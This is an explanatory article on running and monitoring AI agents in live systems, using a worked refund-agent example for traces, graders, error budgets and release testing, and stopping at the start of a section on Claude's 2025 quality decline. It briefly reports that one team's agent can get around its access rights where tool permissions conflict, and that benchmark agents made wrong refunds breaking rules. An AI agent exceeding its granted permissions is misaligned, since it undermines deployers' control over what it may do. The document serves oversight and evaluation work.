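# Running and monitoring live systems in which AI agents make decisions

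## What it takes to run an AI agent in a live system

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which chooses its own steps to complete a task and can act on other computer systems. Where a chatbot would answer a question about a late parcel with text, an agent can look up the parcel, rebook the delivery and refund the postage. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent similarly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling other programs.

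Companies use agents in customer service, insurance, software maintenance and many other fields. These agents run in production systems, meaning the live systems that real customers or staff depend on. The organisation that puts an agent to use is its deployer, a term from European Union law. The operator is the person or team that runs the agent from day to day. Operators have taken most of their methods from the engineers who keep websites and payment systems online. Those methods are good at detecting when a system has stopped working, but they can miss an agent that makes bad decisions while running normally. For example, an agent can respond to every message within two seconds, without any software faults, and still refund the wrong people.

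### One refund request from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a kettle arrived broken and to ask for a refund. The shop's agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the scaffold. The scaffold first puts together a prompt, the text that the model will work from. The prompt contains the customer's message, a description of each tool the agent may use, and the system prompt, which holds the shop's standing instructions on who qualifies for a refund, up to what amount, and what tone to use in replies. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which analyzed data from more than a thousand companies that use its monitoring software, found that system prompts made up 69% of all the text that went into those companies' models in March 2026.

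The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on a supplier's computers, and the model sends back text. This first text is a tool call, meaning a request to another program in a fixed format, in this case to find the customer's orders. The scaffold runs the request, adds the result (one kettle, £34, delivered on Tuesday) to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model's next output might be a message requesting a photograph from the customer, or a second tool call that pays out £34. The model might also hand the case to a member of staff, which operators call escalation. The cycle continues until the model produces a message for the customer instead of a tool call, and the scaffold delivers it.

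The trace is the ordered record of that run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. If the customer writes back a week later that only £3.40 arrived, the operator can see from the trace whether the model entered the wrong amount or the payment program mishandled the right one.

In a conventional refund program, a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance, and the code takes the amount from the order record. In the agent, the model's output determines both the sequence and the amount. Engineers can limit this control by building a refund tool that accepts only an order number and looks up the price itself, or by adding a rule to the scaffold that blocks any refund without a prior lookup.

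### How engineers keep ordinary software running

Much of the established practice comes from Google, whose engineers named it site reliability engineering. The field's handbook, Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, now has a completely rewritten edition that also covers the impact of AI. Engineers start before a release by testing the program on fixed inputs for which they know the right output. If a program passed yesterday and nobody has changed anything, it should pass today.

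Tests never catch every bug. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) reports that Google learned from years of outages to assume that every new release may contain a bug, because some bugs appear only under real use. Engineers therefore release a change to a small part of the service first, the canary, and compare it with the rest, the control. Google's *Canarying Releases* likens this procedure to an A/B test. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared system at Google that analyses the key measurements automatically, after which the release can go ahead, be rolled back or wait for a human decision. Rolling back means reinstalling the previous version, which works because that version is still on file and behaves as it did before.

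Once a change is live, engineers mainly watch four measurements: latency (how long requests take), traffic (how many come in), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how close the system is to its capacity). Cisco's *What are the Golden Signals?* traces these "golden signals" to Google's handbook. When one of them crosses a limit, an alert goes to the on-call engineer, who is responsible for responding at once. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* describes an alert as a sign that something is broken and somebody must fix it immediately, or that something may break soon.

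Teams decide how much failure they will accept by setting a service-level objective, a numerical target for a service over a period. A web shop might want 99.9% of page requests to succeed over 30 days. With ten million requests, that leaves an error budget of 10,000 failures. When the team has used up the budget, it stops making changes and fixes the existing system. The operator of a refund agent can set the same kind of target, such as at most 1% wrong refunds in 30 days, which allows 50 errors in 5,000 refunds. Wrong refunds are harder to count than failed page requests because somebody has to find out which refunds were wrong, while a web server logs failed requests automatically.

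### Where these methods fail for an agent

At SREcon EMEA 2025, a conference for reliability engineers, a panel discussed how the profession should adapt to language models. According to the summary listed in SRE Weekly's *Issue #496*, many of the tools and habits of the past decades no longer fit production AI well. Testing is affected first, because an agent may act differently when given the same input twice.

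The most careful measurements of this come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study that ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, five times per task. One set, τ-bench, simulates customer service, with refunds, changed bookings and cancellations. Where possible, the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls random choice in its output, to zero. Some variation remains even then, partly because of small rounding differences that depend on how busy the supplier's servers are. Reasoning models have no temperature setting, so the researchers left them at their defaults.

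For each task they took the share of successful runs, p, and computed a consistency score of (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails in all five, since the score measures repeatability and leaves accuracy to other measures. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Three out of five give 0.04. Averaged over tasks, the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scored between 0.55 and 0.87 as of November 2026. (Figures from the first preprint are not comparable, because an error in the formula set every task without a unanimous result to zero.)

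An agent that handles a certain kind of refund correctly nine times in ten will usually pass a single test, but its chance of getting five such refunds right in a row is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends repeated runs, with more of them where results vary or mistakes are expensive, and minimum acceptable results that the team sets before it starts. Repeated runs also help to identify why results vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes randomness during the run from ambiguous instructions, which a deployer can address, and from the agent's tendency to try different strategies, some more reliable than others.

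An agent should also respond consistently to different wordings of the same request, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues found that sensitivity to such paraphrases differed a good deal between models, but that most models coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%. Reliability engineers have always tested for time-outs, so a team that applies its old test plan to a new agent may overestimate the agent's reliability.

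The Princeton group does not expect better models to make the problem go away. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steeply but overall reliability rose only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. How small the progress looks depends partly on the scale, though. The tracker's overall reliability score runs from 0.69 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.87 for the highest, so the top agent's shortfall from a perfect 1 is less than half the bottom agent's. The newest models in the test date from mid-2026, and two sets of tasks are a narrow base for claims about agents in general. Still, even the most consistent agent on the list fell short of the repeatability that ordinary software testing depends on, so the problem remains for operators.

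Alarms also fail when an agent makes a valid but wrong request. If the agent asks the payment program to refund £340 instead of £34, the program carries out the request and reports success. Latency is normal and the error count stays at zero. In the τ-bench runs, wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent kind of rule violation for every model, although the latest models broke the rules much less often overall. Another model found these violations by reading through the traces.

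Ordinary monitoring picks up a different kind of error. In Datadog's data, 5% of calls to models returned an error in February 2026 and 2% in March. Rate limits, where the supplier refuses requests above a quota, accounted for 60% of the errors in February and almost a third in March. An operator needs to plan capacity for these failures, but a dashboard that showed only them would not show the £340.

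*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. Developers build agents to choose their own steps, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions before launch, and most deployers can't afford to test multi-step behaviour thoroughly. Reviewing finished outputs also misses errors. The argument is persuasive for an agent with broad access to a company's systems, but less so for a refund agent with three tools and a £50 limit, which can go wrong in far fewer ways.

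Finally, a team can fully roll back an agent only if it controls what changed. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its prompt and the documents it retrieves, and a change in any of these can alter speed, cost and failure rates with no obvious change in the code. Operators use the term drift when an agent's behaviour changes over time without a deliberate change to its task. If the supplier has altered or withdrawn the model, restoring last month's code and prompt will not restore last month's agent. A rollback also does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as transferring money or emailing a customer.

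### How teams ran agents in 2025

The best picture of how companies deal with all this comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six in a final pilot phase. The teams worked on tasks such as insurance approvals, human resources, chemical data and diagnosing computer outages. The researchers also received 306 valid responses to a 47-question survey, and based their main analysis on the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use.

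Most of the surveyed agents have limited autonomy. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and in 47% at most four. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works freely only within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan, and it used a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes cannot reach the live system.

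Two thirds of the surveyed systems are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses, including two that build voice agents. An agent that takes five minutes to do a job is still more than ten times as fast as a colleague who has to fit it in between other duties. Slower responses also help the operator by leaving time for a person to check the result before it takes effect.

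People do most of the checking. Of the teams that answered the question, 74% rely on human evaluation, and 52% use a grader, a second model that scores the agent's work against written criteria. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected results. Some work in regulated fields without public data, where two teams needed months to collect and label their own. Others adapt the agent to each client, so no single test set would fit. Feedback can also come very late. The developers of an insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when a payment fails or a patient's approval is delayed. Programming is an exception because developers can compile the code and run tests on it.

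Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from commercial suppliers. Some keep an old model running alongside the new one, because they have spent months fitting their prompts, scaffold and tests to how the old model behaves, and switching to a more capable one can break the workflow. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as supplied, without training them on their own data. Concern about new versions discourages such training too, since teams would have to repeat it for each one.

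Datadog's figures suggest that this is common. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was still the most common model in the request data Datadog examined for March 2026, even though OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. Keeping an old model saves a team the work of revalidation, but only while the supplier still offers that model.

Pan and colleagues found that developers name reliability as their greatest difficulty, yet the systems are in use. They explain that teams compensate for an unreliable agent by restricting what it can do and where. Six of the interviewed teams allow their agents only to read. For instance, an agent that diagnoses outages writes a bug report and proposes a remedy, and an engineer carries it out. Three teams use sandboxes. One has put its own layer between the agent and the production tools, so that the agent never uses them directly. Another gives the agent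 the same access rights as the employee it is working for, but admits that the agent can get around them where the permissions of different tools conflict. Many companies also start with their own staff, who were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, because an employee who receives a wrong answer does less damage with it than a customer would and can ask an in-house expert.

So the unattended refund agent in the example would have been unusual among these systems. Even the agents that served outside customers mostly supported a human expert, who made the final decision. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

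These percentages should be read with care. Respondents could skip any question, and many did, so only 60 answered the one about steps and 31 the one about evaluation. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true figure behind the 74% could be anywhere from about 59% to 90%. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through their professional networks and at events for agent developers. The interviewed teams are also mainly in the Americas. The main analysis deliberately excludes projects that companies had abandoned, so it cannot show that the restrictions are what separates successful projects from failed ones. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the study as evidence of how practitioners approach the work, not as a fixed estimate of how common each practice is.

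### What later surveys add

Nobody has asked the same questions since, and most of the newer figures come from companies that sell models or monitoring tools. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, surveyed 1,340 people in late November and early December 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Of the respondents, 63% worked at technology firms. The survey found that 57% had agents in production, up from 51% a year earlier, and that customer service was the most common main use, at 27%. *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026*, from the monitoring company Dynatrace, reports that half of agent projects were in production for limited purposes or single departments, and 23% across a whole enterprise.

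On human involvement the sources look remarkably alike, until one asks what each of them counted.

| Source | Period | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | July to October 2025 | deployed systems whose developers rely on human evaluation | 74% |
| LangChain | November to December 2025 | respondents who use human review to evaluate agents | 60% |
| Anthropic | late 2025 to early 2026 | single tool calls that appear to have a human involved in some way | 73% |
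| Dynatrace | 2026 | agents' decisions that a human verifies | 69% |

A company can evaluate its agent with human reviewers every month and let it act alone in between, so we can infer little about the last two rows from the first two. Anthropic's figure comes from nearly a million tool calls that its customers' software made and Claude classified. This method doesn't rely on people describing their own habits, but Anthropic sees only what passes through its models and cannot tell whether a person checks the outcome later. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. But almost half of all the calls were for software engineering and no more than a few per cent were for customer service, so this low average describes programmers' tools better than agents that handle refunds.

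Users appear to be giving agents more autonomy. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the typical stretch of work without a stop stayed at about 45 seconds between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which suggests that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that an agent with less oversight has more room to misread what its user wants. According to Dynatrace, only 13% of companies rely exclusively on fully autonomous agents, while 64% combine autonomous agents with supervised ones.

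A deployer who wants to keep people in the system needs to know how many it requires. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes testing the agent and its reviewers together. To meet a chosen reliability target, the deployer looks for the cheapest rule for sending cases to human review, then confirms the rule on cases not used to choose it. Agents that perform about equally well on their own can differ substantially in how much review they need to reach the same target, so a success rate alone is a poor guide to what an agent will cost to run.

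Any such calculation requires somebody to judge whether the agent's decisions were right, but evaluation is less common than observation. In LangChain's survey, 89% of respondents had some way of observing their agents, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. By comparison, 52% ran the agent against test cases, and 37% evaluated its work in live use. Among those with agents already in production, 23% did no evaluation at all. Many operators therefore have a complete trace of every refund their agent has paid but don't know what share of those refunds was wrong. The available tools may partly explain the lack of evaluation. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, another vendor's survey, fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their observation and evaluation products.

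## Measuring an agent's behaviour: a refund agent worked through

To estimate what share of an agent's refund decisions are wrong, somebody has to judge a sample of them. This section uses an invented example to show the difficulties. An online shop has an agent that decides 10,000 refund requests a day, and 1% of its decisions are wrong. The shop's staff don't know the error rate. To estimate it, they have the traces, a grader and a few human reviewers.

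### What the trace contains

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a common format for agent traces. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats allow monitoring software from different companies to read the same data. A trace consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation. One span covers the whole run and contains a span for each model call and tool call. The trace for the customer with the broken kettle would hold roughly the following.

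| Operation | Type of record | Standard contents | Contents the shop must switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | `invoke_agent` | agent's name and version, conversation number | system prompt, all messages |
| A call to the model | `chat` | model requested, model that responded, length of input and output | messages in and out |
| Looking up the order | `execute_tool` | tool's name, call number, any error | order number sent, details returned |
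| Paying the refund | `execute_tool` | tool's name, call number, any error | amount sent (£34), confirmation returned |
| Grading the decision | evaluation result | name of the check, score, label such as "pass", explanation | |

The last column contains most of what a reviewer needs. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should leave out instructions and messages by default, because they take up a lot of storage and often contain sensitive data. Tool arguments and results are also optional. With default settings, the trace of a £340 refund for a £34 kettle therefore looks the same as the trace of a correct refund. For live systems with sensitive data or high volumes, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

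The standard contents still help with drift, because the operator can see when the model that responded differs from the model requested. The agent's version is useful only if the shop changes it whenever somebody edits the prompt. Otherwise, nobody can match a later rise in errors to the edit. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines how to attach a grader's verdict to the span it concerns. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no attributes for a person's approval or a later complaint, so the shop has to add its own.

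The format is also unfinished, with a status of "Development". Existing software keeps using older field names until its users opt in to the new ones, so two programs in the same company may record the same fact under different names.

### Rules, graders and people

The shop can use ordinary code to check whether the order belonged to this customer, whether the refund was at most the price paid, whether it was the only refund for that item, and whether the agent looked up the order before paying. These checks give the same answer every time, cost almost nothing and can run before the money leaves. The last check is worth having because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but vary the sequence.

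Fixed rules can do much of the checking when somebody has written down the right result. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, including partial refunds, for *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a study by Microsoft and several universities. After each attempt, a program compares the final state of the database with the required one. For a refund, it checks that the right order has changed and that no other customer's has. Only 30 of the tasks also need a check of the agent's final message. Many failed attempts made valid changes to the database and ended without errors, so a plausible reply and no error messages were poor evidence of success.

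Nobody has written down the right result for tomorrow's refund requests, however. A rule can establish that £34 is the price of the kettle but not that the kettle was broken. The shop therefore uses a grader for questions that require reading, such as whether the photograph shows damage, whether a late return qualifies for an exception, or whether the agent promised a refund that it never paid. People decide cases where the policy is unclear or fraud seems likely. They also label the sample of decisions that the shop needs to measure the grader itself. (Limits on spending and permissions work alongside all these checks, and they work even when every check misses the error.)

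### Why most flags are false

Suppose the grader flags 80% of wrong decisions (its sensitivity) and 5% of right ones. Its specificity, the share of right decisions it does not flag, is therefore 95%.

| True error rate | Wrong decisions flagged | Right decisions flagged | Total flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 575 |
| 2% | 160 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 650 |

On a normal day, only 80 of the 575 flags (14%) mark real errors, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Another 20 errors go unflagged. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need 19 hours to check all 575.

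The total is more useful for noticing a change. The daily number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.0575 × 0.9425), or about 23. When the error rate doubles, flags rise by 75 a day, about three standard deviations. An alarm set at 645 flags would go off by chance about once in two years, and would have a slightly better than even chance of going off on the first day of the doubling.

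A daily hand check of 200 random cases takes much longer to show that the error rate has doubled. Reviewers should find 2 errors a day at the normal rate and 4 at the doubled rate, but one day's count isn't enough to tell the two rates apart. They would find 4 or more errors on about one day in seven at the normal rate, and 2 or fewer on about one day in four at the doubled rate. After five days they have read 1,000 cases and should have found either 10 errors or 20, which makes the difference as clear as it was in one day's flags.

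Smaller changes take longer to detect with either method. If the error rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, the grader raises 15 more flags a day, and the shop needs about three weeks of totals for the increase to reach three standard deviations. A problem with one type of request can also be hard to see in the total. Suppose 200 of the daily requests concern gift cards and the agent starts getting 30% of these wrong. The shop's total rises by about 44 flags, less than two standard deviations, but flags on gift cards rise from about 12 to 55. Operators should therefore count flags separately by product, language and type of request, even though more counts will produce more false alarms.

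These calculations assume that requests stay much the same and that errors are independent of each other. A sale or a faulty batch of kettles breaks both assumptions, so in practice the limits have to be wider or allow for the season. Some warning signs can be tracked without a grader, such as the average refund, the share of requests approved, the number of tool calls per case and the share of cases escalated. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) summarises an October 2026 panel at which experts warned that drift can lead to significant errors and recommended continuous evaluation.

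### Correcting for the grader's own errors

The share of decisions flagged, 5.75% in the example, is far from the true error rate of 1%. Flags come from wrong decisions that the grader catches and from right decisions that it misjudges, so

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

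Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for graders. With 575 flags, the shop gets (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%, and with 650 flags, 2%.

A small change in the grader's specificity can change the result a lot. Suppose the agent still gets 1% wrong but the grader's specificity falls from 95% to 94%, perhaps because its supplier has updated the model. The grader now flags 80 wrong decisions and 594 right ones, 674 in all. If the shop still uses 95% in the formula, it gets an error rate of 0.0174 / 0.75, or 2.3%. The agent hasn't changed, but its estimated error rate has more than doubled. If the specificity had risen to 96% instead, the formula would have given a negative error rate.

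So the shop has to know its grader's error rates precisely, which takes a lot of hand-labelling. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader as well as about the cases it graded. In one of its examples, about 200 hand-labelled examples narrow the interval to ten percentage points, which is too wide to be useful to a shop with a 1% error rate. By the paper's variance formula, the shop would need to label more than 13,000 correct decisions to know its monthly error rate to within half a percentage point either way. Checking 1,600 random decisions by hand, without the grader, would give an equally precise estimate. The paper describes conditions in which a grader beats human labels alone, but they do not include very rare errors combined with a 5% false-flag rate. For a shop like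 this one, random hand checks are better for measuring the error rate, and the grader is better for finding individual errors and detecting sudden changes.

Real graders can be about as accurate as the invented one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and compared its answers with human labels on 164 pairs. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%. But the specificity was measured on 94 pairs, so the true figure could be from about 91% to 99%. That range matters little when counting something common, but for the refund agent it would be many times larger than the error rate.

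A grader's error rates can also depend on which model it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two smaller models. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by this number, so a low value magnifies any error in the calibration. In one comparison, applying one model's calibration to both made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to exclude the true result.

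The shop can catch changes in the grader by having it regrade the same few hundred hand-labelled decisions every week. This check won't help if the shop replaces the agent's model, because the grader may judge the new model's messages differently from the old one's. The shop then needs to hand-label some of the new agent's work.

### An ordering agent whose grader blocked nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a grader that performed much worse than 80%. It checked an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated test conversations in English and Mandarin, most with five to nine customer messages, and people read the full transcripts. In a batch of 100 conversations, the readers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic gate, the pass-or-fail check meant to block bad versions of the agent, failed none of the conversations.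 In an overlapping batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring faults. With so few faults, the true share it catches could be from 6% to 55%.

The grader had often recorded the problems. Across 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The scores had no effect on the gate, because its developers had connected it only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed rules. In an earlier set of 381 conversations the gate had failed 121, all because the agent returned no response, so in practice it was detecting only outages.

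Faults that involved several messages were the hardest to catch. In one scenario the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and says to confirm the order anyway. A grader that reads only the last reply cannot tell whether the drinks contain milk. Zhang and colleagues propose showing the grader the cart before and after each message, adding categories for such faults and connecting them to the gate, but have not tested how much this helps. The refund shop could similarly give its grader the order and payment records along with the conversation. The correction formula cannot make up for a gate like this one, because when nothing is flagged it returns an error rate of zero or below, whatever the true rate is.

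The study tested only one agent, and its test conversations deliberately included many difficult ones, so the gate might do better on real customers. Human reviewers also make mistakes. When two people in the study independently labelled the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The shop's reviewers would probably miss some wrong refunds too, so their count is a minimum. Having two people read the same part of the sample would give the shop a rough idea of how many they miss.

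### An error budget for wrong decisions

The shop sets a service-level objective of at most 1% wrong decisions over 30 days. With 300,000 decisions in that period, the error budget is 3,000 wrong decisions. At an error rate of 2%, the agent makes 200 errors a day and uses up the error budget in 15 days. If the shop relies on hand checks and takes five days to notice that the error rate has doubled, the agent will have used a third of the budget by then.

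An agent that normally gets exactly 1% wrong uses up this budget every month, leaving no room for extra errors from trying a new version. The shop needs either a better agent or a looser objective. It also has to estimate how much of the budget it has used, because it never sees most of the errors. Its 200 daily hand checks add up to 6,000 in a month and should find about 60 errors, give or take 15. That implies a true total between about 2,250 and 3,750, so the shop could be well inside its budget or well over it.

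Stopping all changes when the budget runs out may not help if the supplier has changed the agent's model or customers have started asking for different things, because the wrong refunds will continue. The shop should decide beforehand what else to do, such as having staff approve every refund above £20 until the rate of wrong refunds comes down.

A single budget also counts a £3 mistake and a £300 mistake as one error each. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard constraint, because an average can hide a rare but catastrophic failure. The shop could likewise set a monthly limit on money lost and investigate every refund that exceeds the price paid.

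### Succeeding every time

The measure pass^k (read "pass to the k") is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in eight attempts is 0.95^8, or about 66%. In contrast, pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits a programmer who can discard failed attempts, but it doesn't suit a refund agent, because a shop can't discard a wrong refund once it has paid it.

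To estimate pass^k, a tester runs the task n times, counts the successes c, and calculates what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. That share is C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 trials, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten trials are too few to support that interpretation. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time, and one more success in the test would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%. Testers need many more runs than k to get a stable estimate.

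As *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out, raising the single-attempt rate to the power k is valid only if attempts are independent, and real runs often aren't. Runs can fail together because they share a cause, such as an outdated returns policy the agent consults in every case. Tasks also differ in difficulty. An agent that always gets the same 95% of cases right and the other 5% wrong has the same average as before, but its pass^8 across all cases is 95% instead of 66%.

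Li and colleagues tested 18 models on their business tasks, with 20 attempts per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If all tasks had been equally hard and attempts independent, it would have solved only 0.03% of them every time, so its failures were concentrated in the remaining tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts and solved 89% of tasks at least once, but only 11% every time. The shop can send risky cases to staff if failures cluster in recognisable kinds of cases, but not if nearly any case may sometimes go wrong.

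*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis with three attempts per task, found both patterns in one model. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% right at least once and 31% right all three times. In another group of 18, it got none right on any attempt, so repeating those tasks would only have confirmed that it couldn't do them.

A team with a limited testing budget must choose between more cases and more runs per case. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty due to differences between cases from the uncertainty due to variation between runs of the same case. With M cases and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is (τ² + v/N) / M, where τ² measures how much the cases differ in difficulty and v is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs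 per case reduce only v/N. If the shop tests 100 cases and the agent always solves 95 of them and never the other five, the shop's estimate of the agent's success rate on refunds in general remains uncertain by about four percentage points either way, however often the shop repeats the test. More cases would reduce this uncertainty, provided that they resemble real customer requests. Milletarì and Kundu warn that no number of runs makes up for an unrepresentative mix of cases.

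### Finding the step that went wrong

Once the shop knows a refund was wrong, somebody has to find out why. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares an agent's recorded run to the execution trace that programmers inspect when they debug ordinary software. Reading these records takes time, so researchers have tested whether models can do it.

*TRAIL* (2025) was an early benchmark for this, with traces in a format like OpenTelemetry's. According to *CatchBench* (2026), it contains 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors, nearly six per trace. Results on later benchmarks remain low. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces 275 traces from five multi-agent systems, with ten types of technical fault. The best results for diagnosis from a single trace were 24.8% for naming the type of fault, 31% for naming the component where it occurred and 22% for both.

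Models do better on customer service. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested whether seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the critical step in failed runs, and accepted answers up to three steps early. The models averaged between 40% and 44% over seven sets of tasks. They scored 51% to 66% on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, but only 13% to 26% on long programming tasks. Newer models may score higher. The benchmarks count different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly. At the τ²-bench scores, a shop that used one of these models to diagnose wrong refunds would get a wrong answer in at least a third of cases, so it should treat the diagnosis as a suggestion for a reviewer to confirm.

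Reading many traces together can reveal causes that no single trace makes obvious. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system of the same name that tests a hypothesis on every trace in a collection and compares successful runs with failed ones. In one example, 94 of 112 wrong answers that involved Python code came from code that ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model. The refund shop might discover in this way that most of its wrong refunds involve items sold in sets, where the agent refunds the whole set for one broken part.

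### Releasing a new version

Before the shop replaces the agent's model, it can replay old requests in a sandbox. A recorded conversation isn't enough, because the new version may ask a question that the old one never asked, and the recording would have no answer. Li and colleagues therefore use a simulated customer who reveals further facts only when the agent asks. They also reset the database before every attempt, since a refund left over from one attempt would distort the next.

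The shop should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose it runs 500 past requests five times with each version. In 30 cases only the old version succeeds all five times, and in 12 only the new version does. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses McNemar's test for such comparisons. The test ignores the cases on which the versions agree and calculates how often chance would split the other 42 at least this unevenly. That would happen less than 1% of the time, so the new version is probably less dependable, even if its average looks similar.

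An agent that handles 300 replayed cases without a mistake could still have an error rate of up to 1%. The recorded answers may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of cases with recorded answers.

Next, the new version can run unseen in shadow mode, where it receives live requests and records what it would do while staff make the actual decisions. If staff and the agent each get 1% of requests wrong, independently, they disagree on about 2% of the 10,000 daily requests, or 198. Reviewers can then find nearly all the agent's errors by reading only those 198. They will miss cases where both are wrong in the same way, which could be common if a badly written policy misleads both. Shadow mode also works poorly for long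 conversations, because customers reply to what staff wrote and never see the agent's questions.

Finally, the shop gives the new version a small share of real customers, as in a canary release. A crash would show up within minutes, but a rise in wrong decisions takes far longer to detect. With 5% of requests, the new version decides 500 a day. If its error rate is 2% instead of 1%, the grader raises about 33 flags a day instead of 29, and the shop would need more than two weeks to be as sure of the difference as after one day with all its traffic. If reviewers instead check all 500 decisions by hand each day, two days are enough, and the checking takes about 33 hours in total. The trial also limits the damage, because those two days produce about 20 wrong decisions, compared with 400 if every customer had received the new version.

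Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot stage, and repeat the tests afterwards to catch any decline in reliability. But tests detect only the failures they cover. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations missed a decline in the quality of Claude's answers.

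## Worse answers with no outage: Claude in 2025 and 2026

In early August 2025, some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. The service was running normally, and Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the model, which had not itself been changed.

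Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers use it directly through Anthropic or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, so its engineers have to check every infrastructure change on each platform.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

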